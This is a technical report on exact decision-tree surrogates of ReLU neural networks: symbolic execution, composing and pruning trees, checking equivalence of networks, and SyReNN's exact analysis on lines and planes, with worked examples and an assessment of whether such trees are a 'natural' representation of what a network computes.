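# Whether an exact piecewise-linear surrogate is a natural representation of a neural network's semantics

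## What is an exact surrogate, and what is it said to represent?

A neural network is a function whose many numerical settings come from training. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns another list, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. Many networks use a simple component called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The input space of these networks splits into finitely many pieces, and on each piece the network computes one formula of the form Wx + b. Such a formula is called affine, though much of the literature says "linear", and a network with this property is called piecewise linear. In principle, one can list every piece with its formula. A surrogate is any second model that stands in for the network when people or programs analyse it, and this list is an exact surrogate because it returns the same output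 as the network on every input.

Some researchers in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs, go further and hold that the list gives the network's meaning. Schlüter and Nolte (2022), in *Introduction to Symbolic Execution of Neural Networks*, arrange the list as a decision tree, with an affine inequality at each branching and an affine function at each leaf. Since the tree is exact and comes from a straightforward decomposition of the network, they suggest that such trees are "a natural representation of piece-wise linear neural network's semantics". Nobody disputes that the tree and the network give the same outputs. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) separately proves that every feedforward ReLU network (one whose signals run from input to output without loops) has a tree with exactly its behaviour. But one can still dispute in what sense the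 tree represents the network's semantics, and in what sense that representation is natural.

### A network with two units

The function ReLU(z) = max(0, z) returns a positive number unchanged and turns anything else into zero. Each layer of a ReLU network applies an affine function to the previous layer's outputs and then a ReLU to each result. The last layer usually omits the ReLU.

Take one input x and a single hidden layer of two units, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x − 1), with the output f(x) = h₁ − 2h₂. For any given input each unit is either on (its output is positive) or off (its output is zero), and the record of which units are on is the activation pattern. Two units allow four patterns on paper. Three of them occur:

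| Units on | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| neither | x ≤ 0 | 0 |
| first only | 0 < x ≤ 1 | x |
| both | x > 1 | 2 − x |

The fourth pattern, with only the second unit on, is impossible because it would require both x ≤ 0 and x > 1. The table is already an exact surrogate of this small network.

The formulas come out affine for a simple reason. Once the pattern is known, a unit that is on passes its number through, a unit that is off contributes zero, and nothing else in the network bends. An affine function of an affine function is affine again:

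W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂).

For x > 1, this gives x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) do the same for any number of layers. After each hidden layer, they insert a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off, then multiply through.

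The inputs that share an activation pattern form an activation region. Each unit contributes one affine inequality that defines the region, so the region is convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. A linear region is a largest connected open set of inputs on which a single affine formula gives the output. In the table, the two notions agree except at the boundary points 0 and 1. They differ for a network with units h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x) and output h₁ − h₂. Only the first unit is on for positive x, only the second is on for negative x, and neither is on at zero, so there are three activation regions, one of them a single point. The output is x in every case, so the whole line is one linear region.

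With two inputs, a linear region can also be non-convex. Stargalla and colleagues describe a network of six hidden units that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)) and has seven activation regions but only three linear regions. The points (−2, −0.5) and (4, 3.5) both lie in the linear region where the output is −y, yet at their midpoint (1, 1.5) the output is −x. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, observe that much of the literature ignores the difference between the two kinds of region, and they prove that a network never has more linear regions than activation regions. Stargalla and colleagues also count six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in use. Two depend on how the network is built, and the other four, including the one above, depend only on the function it computes.

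### Faithful, global and complete

Schlüter and Nolte call their tree a "faithful, complete (global), and systematic surrogate", treating completeness and globality as one property. The two are worth separating because other methods have only one of them.

A surrogate is faithful if its output equals the network's on every input where the surrogate is defined. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, states the condition as g(x) = h(x) for all x in the domain of interest, and contrasts it with the more common practice of training a simple model to imitate a complicated one. Testing a trained imitation measures how often the two models agree on the test data, but doesn't guarantee that they agree on other inputs. Models other than neural networks can also have faithful surrogates. The survey cites a 2020 result by Vidal and Schiffer, who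 convert a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, into a single tree of the smallest possible size that computes the same function.

A global surrogate covers every input. A decision tree trained on a network's answers is global because it returns an output for any input, but it is not faithful. A surrogate can also be faithful without being global. Several research groups follow one chosen input through a network and read off the formula for its activation region. In the table above, this might yield only the middle row, which is exactly right but only for inputs in that region.

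A complete surrogate gives a network's whole output, while a partial one settles a single property of it. A verifier, for comparison, is a program that proves or refutes a statement about a network, such as that the output of the two-unit network never exceeds 1. This statement is true for every input, but it is also true of a network that always returns 0, so proving it rules out few other functions. Schlüter's doctoral thesis, *Towards Formal Explainability* (2025), distinguishes verifiers from exact surrogates in this way, because verifiers provide guarantees only for certain properties, such as robustness to small changes in the input.

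An exact surrogate is faithful, global and complete. The surrogates most practitioners know are much more limited. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explains one prediction at a time by learning a simple model around the input. As *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) summarises it, LIME samples inputs near the one of interest, collects the network's predictions for them, and fits a linear model that uses few features. It treats features with large coefficients as important for that prediction.

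Suppose someone wants to explain the two-unit network at x = 0.9 and samples the inputs 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3. The outputs are 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7. An ordinary least-squares line through these points is 0.3x + 0.47 (LIME itself gives nearer samples more weight). The line returns 0.74 at x = 0.9, where the network returns 0.9, and 1.37 at x = 3, where the network returns −1. Its slope of 0.3 matches no row of the table, because the samples lie on both sides of the peak at x = 1 and the line averages the rise with the fall. If the samples had all fallen between 0.8 and 1, the fit would have been y = x, which matches the network exactly over that range. The explanation therefore depends on how widely one samples, and the 2019 paper lists sampling among the sources of uncertainty that LIME users should not overlook.

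SHAP, the other standard method, also scores the features behind a single prediction. Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues (2023) group it with LIME in *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations*. They say that both methods observe the network at a few perturbed copies of one input and describe the results with a simple model, which can miss important behaviour and lead to large, uncontrolled errors. This is a fair criticism of the lack of guarantees, but a weaker objection to the methods' usefulness, because a slope of 0.3 is a reasonable answer to a question about the average trend between 0.5 and 1.3. LIME also works on any classifier whose predictions one can obtain, whereas the exact list exists only for piecewise-linear networks and can be very long.

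### Three senses of "semantics"

In programming-language theory, the simplest notion of a program's meaning is its denotation, the function from inputs to outputs, regardless of how the program computes it. Schlüter and colleagues define the denotation of a ReLU network by composing the functions of its layers. They prove in their correctness theorem that the tree has the same denotation as the network, and in this sense the tree represents the network's semantics.

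"Semantics" can also refer to the procedure, for which Schlüter and colleagues give rules that they call operational semantics. Each rule carries out one step on the current list of numbers, and a label records whether a ReLU let its number through or replaced it with zero. The network above that computes x from two hidden units takes the input 5 to the pair (5, −5), then to (5, 0), then to 5. A network with a single affine layer takes 5 straight to 5. The two networks have the same denotation but follow different procedures. Schlüter and colleagues also prove that the step-by-step rules always arrive at the output that the denotation prescribes, which guarantees that the procedure is correct but does not make two procedures with the same results identical. The tree keeps part of the procedure, since its inequalities come from the ReLUs in the order in which the network applies them, but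 Schlüter and Nolte discard the intermediate values because they consider them mostly not of interest.

The third sense concerns what the internal states stand for. If some combination of hidden units becomes active whenever a photograph contains a wheel, one might say that the combination means "wheel", much as a word has a meaning. Schlüter's thesis explains why such readings are hard to obtain. The states that a network learns are non-linear, distributed (spread over many units at once) and sub-symbolic (they need not correspond to anything that has a name). His tree replaces the hidden layers with inequalities and formulas over the original input, and he counts this as an advantage because it removes two sources of opacity. But a tree without hidden layers cannot show what the network's hidden layers represent, and a proof about denotations does not bear on that question.

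### Four things "natural" could mean

There is no established standard for when a representation counts as natural, and the researchers who use the word do not define it. This report provisionally divides the question into the four tests below and applies them in the rest of the text. A representation could pass some of them and fail others.

One meaning of "natural" is that the representation is canonical, which means that it depends only on the function, so two networks that compute the same function have the same representation. Schlüter and colleagues treat the pair (W, b) as the canonical form of an affine function, because two affine functions are equal exactly when their pairs are. A canonical form is harder to define for piecewise-linear functions. A list with one row per activation region is not canonical, because it has three rows for the two-unit network that computes x and one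 row for the one-layer network that computes the same function.

The representation might instead be natural because the operations that people apply to networks also work on it. Engineers feed the output of one network into another, and analysts subtract one network from another to see where they differ. If one can carry out the same operations directly on the surrogates and get a correct surrogate of the result, the representation suits networks in a way that an arbitrary encoding would not. Schlüter and colleagues mean something close to this when they write that the agreement between several ways of building their trees "indicates that the TADS setup is natural". TADS, short for typed affine decision structures, is their name for the trees and for the more compact graphs made by merging equivalent parts.

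An accurate description may still strike most people as unnatural if it is many times longer than the thing it describes. The two-unit network needs only three rows, but n units allow up to 2ⁿ patterns, and Schlüter and Nolte themselves expect that size will probably always be a problem for the full tree.

Finally, a representation can be natural for a purpose if it suits the questions people ask. Schlüter's thesis points out that these questions vary with the person and the stakes. A listener who wonders why a music service played a certain song may be content to hear that it belongs to a favourite genre. When a self-driving car identifies a stop sign, the explanation that the sign looks like other stop signs is probably insufficient, since it leaves open whether the car would detect the same sign in bad weather. An exact surrogate determines the network's answer for every possible array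 of pixels, including those that show rain. But its inequalities refer only to pixel values, so someone has to specify which arrays count as rain before using the surrogate to answer the question.

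## How is a ReLU network turned into an equivalent decision tree?

Since the 1970s, software engineers have used symbolic execution to examine what a program does on all its inputs at once. They run the program on a variable x instead of a concrete number and record every intermediate value as a formula in x. Where the program branches on a condition that involves x, they follow both branches and record the condition for each. Schlüter and Nolte apply this method to ReLU networks. They rewrite the network as a program made only of assignments, linear arithmetic and if-then-else branches, then execute that program symbolically. The result has the same denotation as the network, and "semantics" below means only denotation.

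Feedforward ReLU networks are easier to analyze path by path than ordinary software, where a loop can produce infinitely many paths and a branch condition can be very hard to decide. A feedforward network has no loops, so it has finitely many paths. Along any one path, every value is an affine function of the input, so every branch condition is an affine inequality. The remaining difficulty is that the number of paths can double with every unit.

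### The symbolic execution rules

Schlüter and colleagues describe each stage of the execution by a state ⟨N, α, π⟩. N is the part of the network that is still to be processed. The affine function α leads from the original input to the current list of numbers, and the path condition π is the conjunction of inequalities that an input must satisfy to reach this state. At the start N is the whole network, α is the identity and π is simply "true". The execution handles ReLUs one unit at a time, so each step involves at most one decision:

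1. If the next component is an affine function α′, replace α by α′ ∘ α and leave π alone.
2. If the next component is a ReLU on the i-th number, make two states. In one of them the unit is on: α stays as it is, and π gains the inequality α(x)ᵢ ≥ 0. In the other the unit is off: the i-th row of α becomes zero, and π gains α(x)ᵢ < 0.
3. If no component remains, stop. The state now holds a formula, α, and the region on which it applies, π.

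The inequality in the second rule applies to a number computed inside the network, but α expresses that number in terms of the original input, so every test is a test on the input.

Under these rules, an input that makes the number exactly zero takes the "on" branch. Counting the unit as off there, as in the two-unit examples above, would work equally well because ReLU(0) = 0 either way. The choice only affects which activation pattern includes the boundary.

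### All four paths of the network for |x − y|

Schlüter and colleagues use a network that computes |x − y| as their running example. This function extends the logical operation XOR to real numbers, since it returns 0 at the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) of the unit square and 1 at the other two. The hidden units are h₁ = max(0, x − y) and h₂ = max(0, y − x), and the output is h₁ + h₂.

The first affine layer turns the identity into the pair (x − y, y − x) and adds no condition. The first unit's ReLU then splits this state on x − y ≥ 0, and the second unit's ReLU splits both resulting states on y − x ≥ 0. The last layer adds the two entries.

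| First unit | Second unit | Path condition | Inputs | Pair before the last layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x − y ≥ 0 and y − x < 0 | x > y | (x − y, 0) | x − y |
| off | on | x − y < 0 and y − x ≥ 0 | x < y | (0, y − x) | y − x |
| on | on | x − y ≥ 0 and y − x ≥ 0 | x = y | (x − y, y − x) | 0 |
| off | off | x − y < 0 and y − x < 0 | none | (0, 0) | 0 |

Two of the patterns cover the two halves of the plane. When both units are on, the entries cancel and the formula is 0, which is correct because the condition holds only on the line x = y. The formula is also 0 when both units are off. That would be wrong almost everywhere, but no input satisfies both x < y and y < x.

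Each split becomes an inner node that holds its inequality, and each finished α becomes a leaf. Here the root tests x − y ≥ 0 and both of its children test y − x ≥ 0, which gives four leaves. There is no need to store π separately, since the tests on the path from the root to a leaf already give it.

### Why the outputs agree

Schlüter and colleagues prove the construction correct for every ReLU network N and every input x. They show that x satisfies the condition of exactly one finished path, and that the affine function at the end of that path returns N's output at x. The proof uses two inductions over the steps of the execution.

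The first of them shows that the path conditions partition the input space at every stage, so each input belongs to exactly one state. At the start there is only one state, and its condition admits every input. An affine step leaves the conditions unchanged. A ReLU step splits a state's region into the part where α(x)ᵢ ≥ 0 and the part where α(x)ᵢ < 0, which cannot overlap or leave a gap.

The other induction compares the symbolic run with an ordinary one. Let x₀ be a concrete input and xₖ the list of numbers that the network has computed from it after k steps. The claim is that the state to which x₀ belongs after k steps satisfies αₖ(x₀) = xₖ. This holds at the start because α is the identity. If it holds after k steps, there are three cases:

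- When the next component is an affine function α′, the network computes α′(xₖ), and the new symbolic function gives α′(αₖ(x₀)), which is the same list.
- When the next component is a ReLU and the i-th number is at least zero, the network leaves the list unchanged. The input x₀ satisfies the new inequality of the "on" state, whose α has not changed either.
- When the i-th number is negative, the network sets it to zero, x₀ satisfies the inequality of the "off" state, and the zeroed row of α has the same effect.

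After the last component, xₖ is the output, which completes the proof. For the input (1, 0), the |x − y| network computes (1, −1), replaces the −1 with 0 to get (1, 0), and returns 1. The path with the first unit on and the second off has the functions (x − y, y − x), then (x − y, 0), then x − y. At (1, 0), these equal (1, −1), (1, 0) and 1, which match the network's values at each step.

### OpenBox and Aytekin's tree

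Before this proof, *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) had already shown that a piecewise-linear classifier is equivalent to a set of linear classifiers, each applying to one convex polytope (a region with flat sides) of the input space. Its method, OpenBox, finds the linear formula for one chosen input, which is the formula at the end of a single path of the symbolic execution. OpenBox also allows activation functions with more than two linear pieces, with one possible state of the unit for each piece.

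Chu and colleagues wanted explanations that are exact and also consistent, meaning that similar inputs receive similar explanations. Consistency is guaranteed within a polytope, where all inputs share a formula, but not across a boundary. For example, the |x − y| network outputs 0.01 for both of the nearby inputs (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1), yet their formulas, x − y and y − x, have opposite signs.

Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, arranged the activation patterns as a tree. Each hidden unit contributes a test. Multiplying the unit's weights through the earlier layers, given the on/off choices made so far, gives the test's coefficients. Before any pruning, the result is equivalent to the tree that symbolic execution produces. Schlüter and colleagues add the link to program semantics and a set of operations that work directly on the trees. Composition is the most important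 of these operations for building the trees.

### Composing trees layer by layer

One can build a small tree for each component of the network and join the trees, instead of executing the whole network at once. An affine layer is a tree with a single leaf, and one ReLU is a tree with one test and two leaves.

To compose two trees, Schlüter and colleagues replace every leaf of the first with a copy of the second. The second tree's inequalities and leaves take the first tree's output z as input, but the composed tree may refer only to the original input x, so they rewrite each copy in terms of x. Under a leaf with the affine function α, each inequality p(z) becomes p(α(x)), and each leaf α′(z) becomes α′(α(x)).

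ReLU(3·ReLU(x) + 2) is an example from Schlüter's thesis. The tree for the inner ReLU tests x ≥ 0 and has the leaves x and 0. The tree for the outer function, ReLU(3z + 2), where z is the inner ReLU's output, tests 3z + 2 ≥ 0 and has the leaves 3z + 2 and 0. Under the leaf x, this test becomes 3x + 2 ≥ 0, with the leaves 3x + 2 and 0. Under the leaf 0, it becomes 2 ≥ 0, with the leaves 2 and 0. The second tree's inequality becomes two different tests because each leaf of the first tree substitutes a different formula for z. Schlüter compares the first function to a lens that distorts the space in which the second tree's inequalities lie.

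Adding two trees also means copying one under every leaf of the other, but the inequalities stay the same because both trees take the same input. Schlüter and colleagues prove that the composed tree computes the second function applied to the output of the first, and that composing a network's components in order produces the same tree as executing the network as a whole.

This method can include any piecewise-linear component once somebody has written its tree. The leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small factor such as 0.1 instead of setting them to zero, needs one test and two leaves, as the ReLU does. Classifiers usually end with argmax, which picks the class with the highest score. A tree can represent argmax's jumps from one class to another, which no ReLU network can do.

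The open-source library affinitree, which accompanies the thesis, implements this procedure. The user starts with an empty tree, applies affine layers to it and composes it with predefined or custom trees for the activation functions. One sample network takes seven numbers summarising an image of a handwritten digit and has three hidden layers of five units each, followed by ten outputs. Its 15 hidden units allow at most 2¹⁵ = 32,768 activation patterns. The developers of affinitree describe the finished tree as "a complete semantic replica of the network", which is true of the denotation.

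### Removing paths that no input follows

The composed tree for ReLU(3·ReLU(x) + 2) has four leaves, two of which no input can reach. One requires x ≥ 0 and 3x + 2 < 0, and the other requires x < 0 and 2 < 0, both of which are impossible. Deleting these infeasible paths leaves a tree that computes the same function with one test, x ≥ 0, and two leaves, 3x + 2 and 2.

Linear programming, the standard method for optimising a linear quantity under linear inequalities, can find infeasible paths. Schlüter shows that a path is infeasible exactly when the linear program with the path's inequalities as constraints has no solution. The choice of objective doesn't matter, since the check only tests whether any point satisfies the constraints. Many solvers first look for a valid point and then improve on it, so with a constant objective they can stop after the first phase. Each check takes polynomial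 time. The 2023 paper had instead used SMT solvers, which handle much more general logical formulas.

The order of the checks matters because every extension of an infeasible path is also infeasible. If a node two levels below the root of a balanced tree is infeasible, a quarter of the tree can be removed with it. Schlüter therefore works from the root down and prunes after composing each layer, before the next layer multiplies the leaves. An infeasible node left in place at depth 10 would have about a million leaves below it by depth 30.

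A binary tree with n leaves has 2n − 2 nodes below its root, so checking each one separately would take 2n − 2 linear programs. Schlüter reduces this to n by storing witnesses. Whenever the solver finds a node feasible, it returns a point that reaches the node, and the algorithm stores that point as the node's witness. Any input that reaches a node must continue to one of its two children, so evaluating the node's inequality at the witness proves one child feasible with almost no computation, and only the other child requires a linear program.

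In the example, suppose the witness for x ≥ 0 is x = 1. There, 3x + 2 = 5, so the "on" child is feasible and inherits the witness. The solver only has to check whether x ≥ 0 and 3x + 2 < 0 can both hold. It finds no solution, so the algorithm deletes the "off" child and everything below it. Since only one child is left, the test is redundant and the algorithm can remove it too. Schlüter recommends going through the tree depth-first, which needs less memory and suits solvers that can reuse their previous work when a new problem only adds one inequality.

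In the |x − y| tree, an implementation has to handle strict inequalities carefully, because linear programs normally use ≤ rather than <. If the impossible condition "x < y and y < x" is relaxed to "x ≤ y and y ≤ x", every point on the line x = y satisfies it, and the solver reports the path as feasible. A related program in the thesis avoids this by finding the largest ball that fits inside the region. For a region defined by Aᵢx ≤ bᵢ, it maximises the radius r subject to Aᵢx + ‖Aᵢ‖r ≤ bᵢ. Here the constraints are x − y + √2·r ≤ 0 and y − x + √2·r ≤ 0. Adding them gives r ≤ 0, so the maximum radius is zero, which means the region has no interior.

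The path with both units on also has radius zero, because its region is only a line, so we can delete it too. Inputs on the line then go to the neighbouring leaf x − y, which correctly returns 0 there. This leaves the tree a person would write: if x ≥ y, return x − y, and otherwise return y − x.

Schlüter tried pruning on 3,000 small trained networks and found infeasible paths in every architecture. In the first hidden layer, they occurred only when the layer had more units than the network had inputs. The |x − y| network has an infeasible path with two units and two inputs, but only because its units' weights, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), are exact opposites, which practically never happens in training.

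Classifiers allow a further simplification, because after argmax the leaves hold classes instead of formulas. When both children of a node are leaves with the same class, one leaf can replace the node. A single bottom-up pass finds all of these cases. According to Schlüter, the merging rarely gets far up the tree, although most nodes of a binary tree are near the bottom anyway.

### Exact pieces on lines and planes

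Pruning removes paths that no input follows, but a network can still have too many feasible paths to list. One option is to build a tree that is exact on only part of the input space, which takes one extra affine layer at the front of the network. For example, if a network has four inputs and only the first and last need to vary, the layer (s, t) ↦ (s, c₂, c₃, t) fixes the other two at chosen values. The symbolic execution then has two variables instead of four.

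Sotoudeh, Tao and Thakur designed *SyReNN* to analyze piecewise-linear networks on slices of the input space. The user supplies a network and a line segment or flat polygon, and SyReNN divides that slice into pieces on each of which the network is affine. The result is faithful and complete, but only for the chosen slice.

SyReNN also works layer by layer, starting with the slice as a single piece. Affine layers never require a cut. At a ReLU layer, the algorithm computes each unit's value at the corners of each piece. If a unit's value is positive at one corner and negative at another, the algorithm cuts the piece where the value is zero, which is the boundary between on and off. The network up to this layer is affine on the piece, so the unit's value changes at a constant rate along each edge. If the values u at V and u′ at V′ have opposite signs, the cut crosses the edge at a fraction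 u/(u − u′) of the way from V to V′. The algorithm repeats this until no unit changes sign within a piece.

On the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 3), the first unit of the |x − y| network falls from 1 to −3, so the cut comes a quarter of the way along, at (0.75, 0.75). The second unit rises from −1 to 3 and is 0 at the cut, so it needs no further cut. The output falls from 1 to 0 on the first of the two pieces and rises from 0 to 3 on the second. The infeasible path never arises, and the line x = y appears only as the point that the pieces share, so there is nothing to prune.

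This is fast because SyReNN stores each piece by its corners rather than its inequalities. To find which units change sign on a piece, it compares a few signs, whereas with inequalities it would have to solve a linear program. To pass a piece through an affine layer, it multiplies the corners by a matrix. Doing the same with inequalities can require eliminating variables, and the classical method for that takes doubly exponential time. Cutting a shape known only by its corners is hard in general but easy in two dimensions, where a line that cuts through a convex polygon crosses exactly two edges.

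Sotoudeh and colleagues measured the difference on a network from ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. Moving one polygon through the first layer in inequality form took over 0.1 seconds, or almost an hour for some 30,000 pieces at that rate. SyReNN needed about 0.1 seconds for the whole slice. In a second comparison, a commercial solver took over 0.3 seconds to determine a single feasible pattern, using one variable for every unit in the network. This comparison is less relevant to decision trees such as Affinitree's, whose linear programs contain only the input variables.

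#### What the slices are good for

The ACAS Xu network has 300 units and five inputs that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. It returns one of five advisories, such as "weak left" or "clear of conflict". Sotoudeh and colleagues chose eight combinations of the two aircraft's speeds and the intruder's heading, and for each they mapped the network's advice at every relative position. Each of these slices of the input space had between 30,769 and 38,965 pieces, and SyReNN computed each one in 0.09 to 0.12 seconds.

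They compared this with DeepPoly, a method that computes guaranteed outer bounds on a network's outputs. With each slice divided into 625 cells, DeepPoly took around 26 seconds per slice and left most of the interesting area undecided. With 10,000 cells it took about seven minutes and still gave only approximate boundaries. DeepPoly was designed to verify robustness on regions with many dimensions, where SyReNN does not work, so the comparison shows the value of a specialised method, not that SyReNN is better in general. The exact map also revealed a possible danger in one area behind the aircraft, where the network can respond to an intruder on the left by recommending a weak left turn, towards the intruder.

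For image classifiers, the slices were planes through the input space, which has 784 dimensions for the handwritten digits of MNIST and 3,072 for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. In the digit example, the three corners of a triangle are images of a five, and the points between them are blends of these images. The map shows exactly where the network stops recognising the blend as a five. Sotoudeh and colleagues report these sizes and running times:

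| Images | Network | Units | Pieces in the plane | Seconds on CPU | Seconds on GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 layers, width 100 | 210 | 7,852 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| MNIST | 9 layers, width 200 | 1,610 | 460,236 | 5.40 | 1.76 |
| MNIST | 6 layers, width 500 | 3,000 | 665,990 | 78.27 | 3.70 |
| MNIST | small convolutional | 3,604 | 430,502 | 9.12 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 layers, width 100 | 410 | 37,682 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
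| CIFAR-10 | 9 layers, width 200 | 1,810 | 1,523,301 | 25.28 | 4.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 layers, width 500 | 3,000 | 295,888 | 19.60 | 1.92 |

The number of pieces depends on more than the number of units. On the same plane, the CIFAR-10 network with 1,810 units had five times as many pieces as the one with 3,000.

Lines are enough for integrated gradients, a method that scores how much each input feature contributed to an output. It starts from a baseline input x′, such as an all-black image, and follows the straight line to the actual input x. The score of feature i is

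IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt.

Implementations used to approximate the integral by sampling points on the line. But the gradient of a piecewise-linear network is constant on each piece, so the integral is a finite sum once the pieces are known. For |x − y| with the baseline (1, 0) and the input (0, 3), the derivative with respect to x is 1 on the first quarter of the line and −1 on the rest, which averages to −0.5. The score for x is (0 − 1)(−0.5) = 0.5, and the score for y is (3 − 0)(0.5) = 1.5. They sum to 2, which is the change in output from 1 to 3. Sotoudeh and colleagues used the exact values to show that the existing sampling schemes were not accurate enough, and the maintainers of the official implementation switched to a better one. For 100 lines, the computation took 21 seconds on a small convolutional network and 616 seconds on a large one.

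Another application is repairing a network. Suppose a digit classifier should also recognise its images in fog of any density. In pixel space, all the foggy versions of one image lie on a line segment. Sotoudeh and colleagues first convert the network into an equivalent one with two copies of its weights. One copy determines which units are on, and the other determines the values that pass through them. Changing only the second copy leaves the pieces where they are. The network is affine within each piece, so it meets a linear requirement throughout the piece if it meets it at the corners. Repairing the network on infinitely many inputs therefore becomes a linear program over finitely many points.

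On the ACAS Xu network, such a repair took under 22 seconds and did not reduce accuracy on the original task. Ordinary retraining was still running after an hour and had raised the number of errors among the sampled repair points from 3 to 181. Results on the foggy digits were more mixed. For 100 lines, repairing one layer took 18 seconds, reduced accuracy on clear digits by 5.9 percentage points and raised it on other foggy digits by 46. One of the retraining set-ups took 2 seconds, with a 3.2-point loss on clear digits and a 60-point gain on other foggy digits, but retraining could not provide a guarantee for every density of fog on the chosen lines.

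All of these results are exact up to rounding. SyReNN uses floating-point numbers, so a corner may be slightly out of place, but anyone who needs full precision can switch to exact fractions or confirm the result in a second pass. The restriction to two dimensions is harder to remove. The first version of the paper, *SyReNN* (2021), left larger dimensions to future work. In the later version, Sotoudeh and colleagues give an algorithm for any number of dimensions and prove it correct, but when they tried such approaches, keeping track of all the faces of the pieces added too much overhead. A polygon can be stored as an ordered list of corners, since each edge joins two neighbouring corners, but they know of no equally compact record for shapes in higher dimensions.

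## Why might the tree be the natural description of the network?

Schlüter and colleagues never set out their case for naturalness as a single argument, but its parts are in their 2023 paper and in Schlüter's thesis. "Semantics" here means the denotation. Put together, the argument has five premises:

1. The tree has exactly the same denotation as the network.
2. Each leaf holds an affine function as a pair (W, b), and this pair is canonical.
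3. Sums, differences and compositions of networks correspond to operations on their trees, and these operations give correct trees.
4. The tree has no hidden layers, so it lacks the distributed, non-linear intermediate states that make networks hard to read.
5. Researchers commonly count decision trees and linear models as interpretable, and the tree is made of both.

Schlüter and colleagues (2023) conclude that the tree is a natural representation of what a piecewise-linear network computes. Symbolic execution and layer-by-layer composition give the same tree, and adding two trees through their leaves gives the same result as adding the functions they represent. From these results, they infer that the "consistency of viewpoints and operational handling indicates that the TADS setup is natural". This agreement supports their conclusion but doesn't prove it, since several constructions could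 also agree on a clumsy representation.

The most secure premise is that the tree and the network have the same denotation, and researchers with other aims have reached the same result. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) proves it for networks with a single output unit, and *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) constructs an equivalent tree for ReLU controllers that end in an argmax. The fact that they all arrived at a tree is slight evidence that the tree is natural, though they also all split the input space on one ReLU at a time, which makes a tree hard to avoid.

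### The algebra of affine decision trees

Schlüter carries out every operation on two trees in the same way as composition, by copying the second tree under each leaf of the first. Each operation then needs only two rules, one for the tests in the copy and one for combining the leaves. If α is the leaf of the first tree and β the leaf of the second, the rules are:

| Operation | Tests in the copy | New leaf |
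|---|---|---|
| sum | unchanged | α + β |
| difference | unchanged | α − β |
| equality | unchanged | whether α equals β |
| composition | rewritten in terms of α | β applied to the output of α |

Multiplying a tree by a number changes only its leaves. The "typed" in "typed affine decision structures" refers to the numbers of inputs and outputs. Adding two trees requires them to have the same numbers of inputs and outputs, and composing them requires the second to take as many inputs as the first has outputs.

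Within these limits, Schlüter and colleagues prove that trees form a vector space under addition and scaling, as ordinary functions do. The vector space laws hold only if trees that compute the same function are treated as equal. For example, subtracting the tree for ReLU(x) from itself gives a tree with four leaves: 0, x, −x and 0. The leaves x and −x are on infeasible paths, which require both x ≥ 0 and x < 0. The tree therefore computes the zero function, but it must be simplified to become the one-leaf tree for zero.

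If the two trees have r₁ and r₂ leaves, the new tree has at most r₁ · r₂, so two trees with 1,000 leaves each can produce one with a million. Schlüter and colleagues measure running time in terms of the number of regions, counting one for each path, and every operation in the table is quadratic in that number. The worst case is exponential in the size of the original networks, because the trees themselves can be exponentially large.

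### Deciding whether two networks agree

Two networks are equivalent if they have the same denotation, which is the case exactly when the difference of their trees is zero on every input. A program can decide this by subtracting one tree from the other, removing the infeasible paths and checking whether the difference is zero at every remaining leaf.

Because the leaves are in canonical form, a program can check whether an affine function is zero throughout a region with an interior by checking whether the stored W and b are both zero. This does not work on regions without an interior. On the line x = y, the formula x − y always returns 0 although its W is not zero. Because ReLU networks are continuous, a program can first delete the paths that lead to such regions, as in the |x − y| tree.

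If the networks are not equivalent, the difference tree also gives every region where they disagree, with a formula for the size and sign of the difference. A verifier that refutes equivalence typically returns only one input on which the networks disagree.

Exact equivalence is rarely what an engineer needs, since two separately trained networks almost never have it. A more useful property is ε-similarity, which means that the outputs never differ by more than a chosen ε. If d is the difference between two outputs, Schlüter and colleagues compute

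ReLU(d − ε) + ReLU(−d − ε).

This is 0 when the difference d lies between −ε and ε, and otherwise it is the amount by which d exceeds ε in size. The networks are ε-similar exactly when the resulting tree is zero everywhere.

Take ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 0.2) with ε = 0.1. Their difference tree has three feasible paths:

| Inputs | Difference | Excess over 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| x < 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 ≤ x < 0.2 | x | 0 up to x = 0.1, then x − 0.1 |
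| x ≥ 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The two functions are 0.2-similar because they never differ by more than 0.2. They are not 0.1-similar, and the tree shows that this stricter condition fails exactly when x > 0.1.

Schlüter and colleagues state that this check is also quadratic in the number of regions, but that depends on the implementation. Because the formula contains d twice, building a separate tree for each half and adding the two could produce on the order of (r₁ · r₂)² leaves before pruning. The check stays quadratic if one builds the difference tree once and composes it with a four-leaf tree for the whole formula.

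### Two networks trained on XOR

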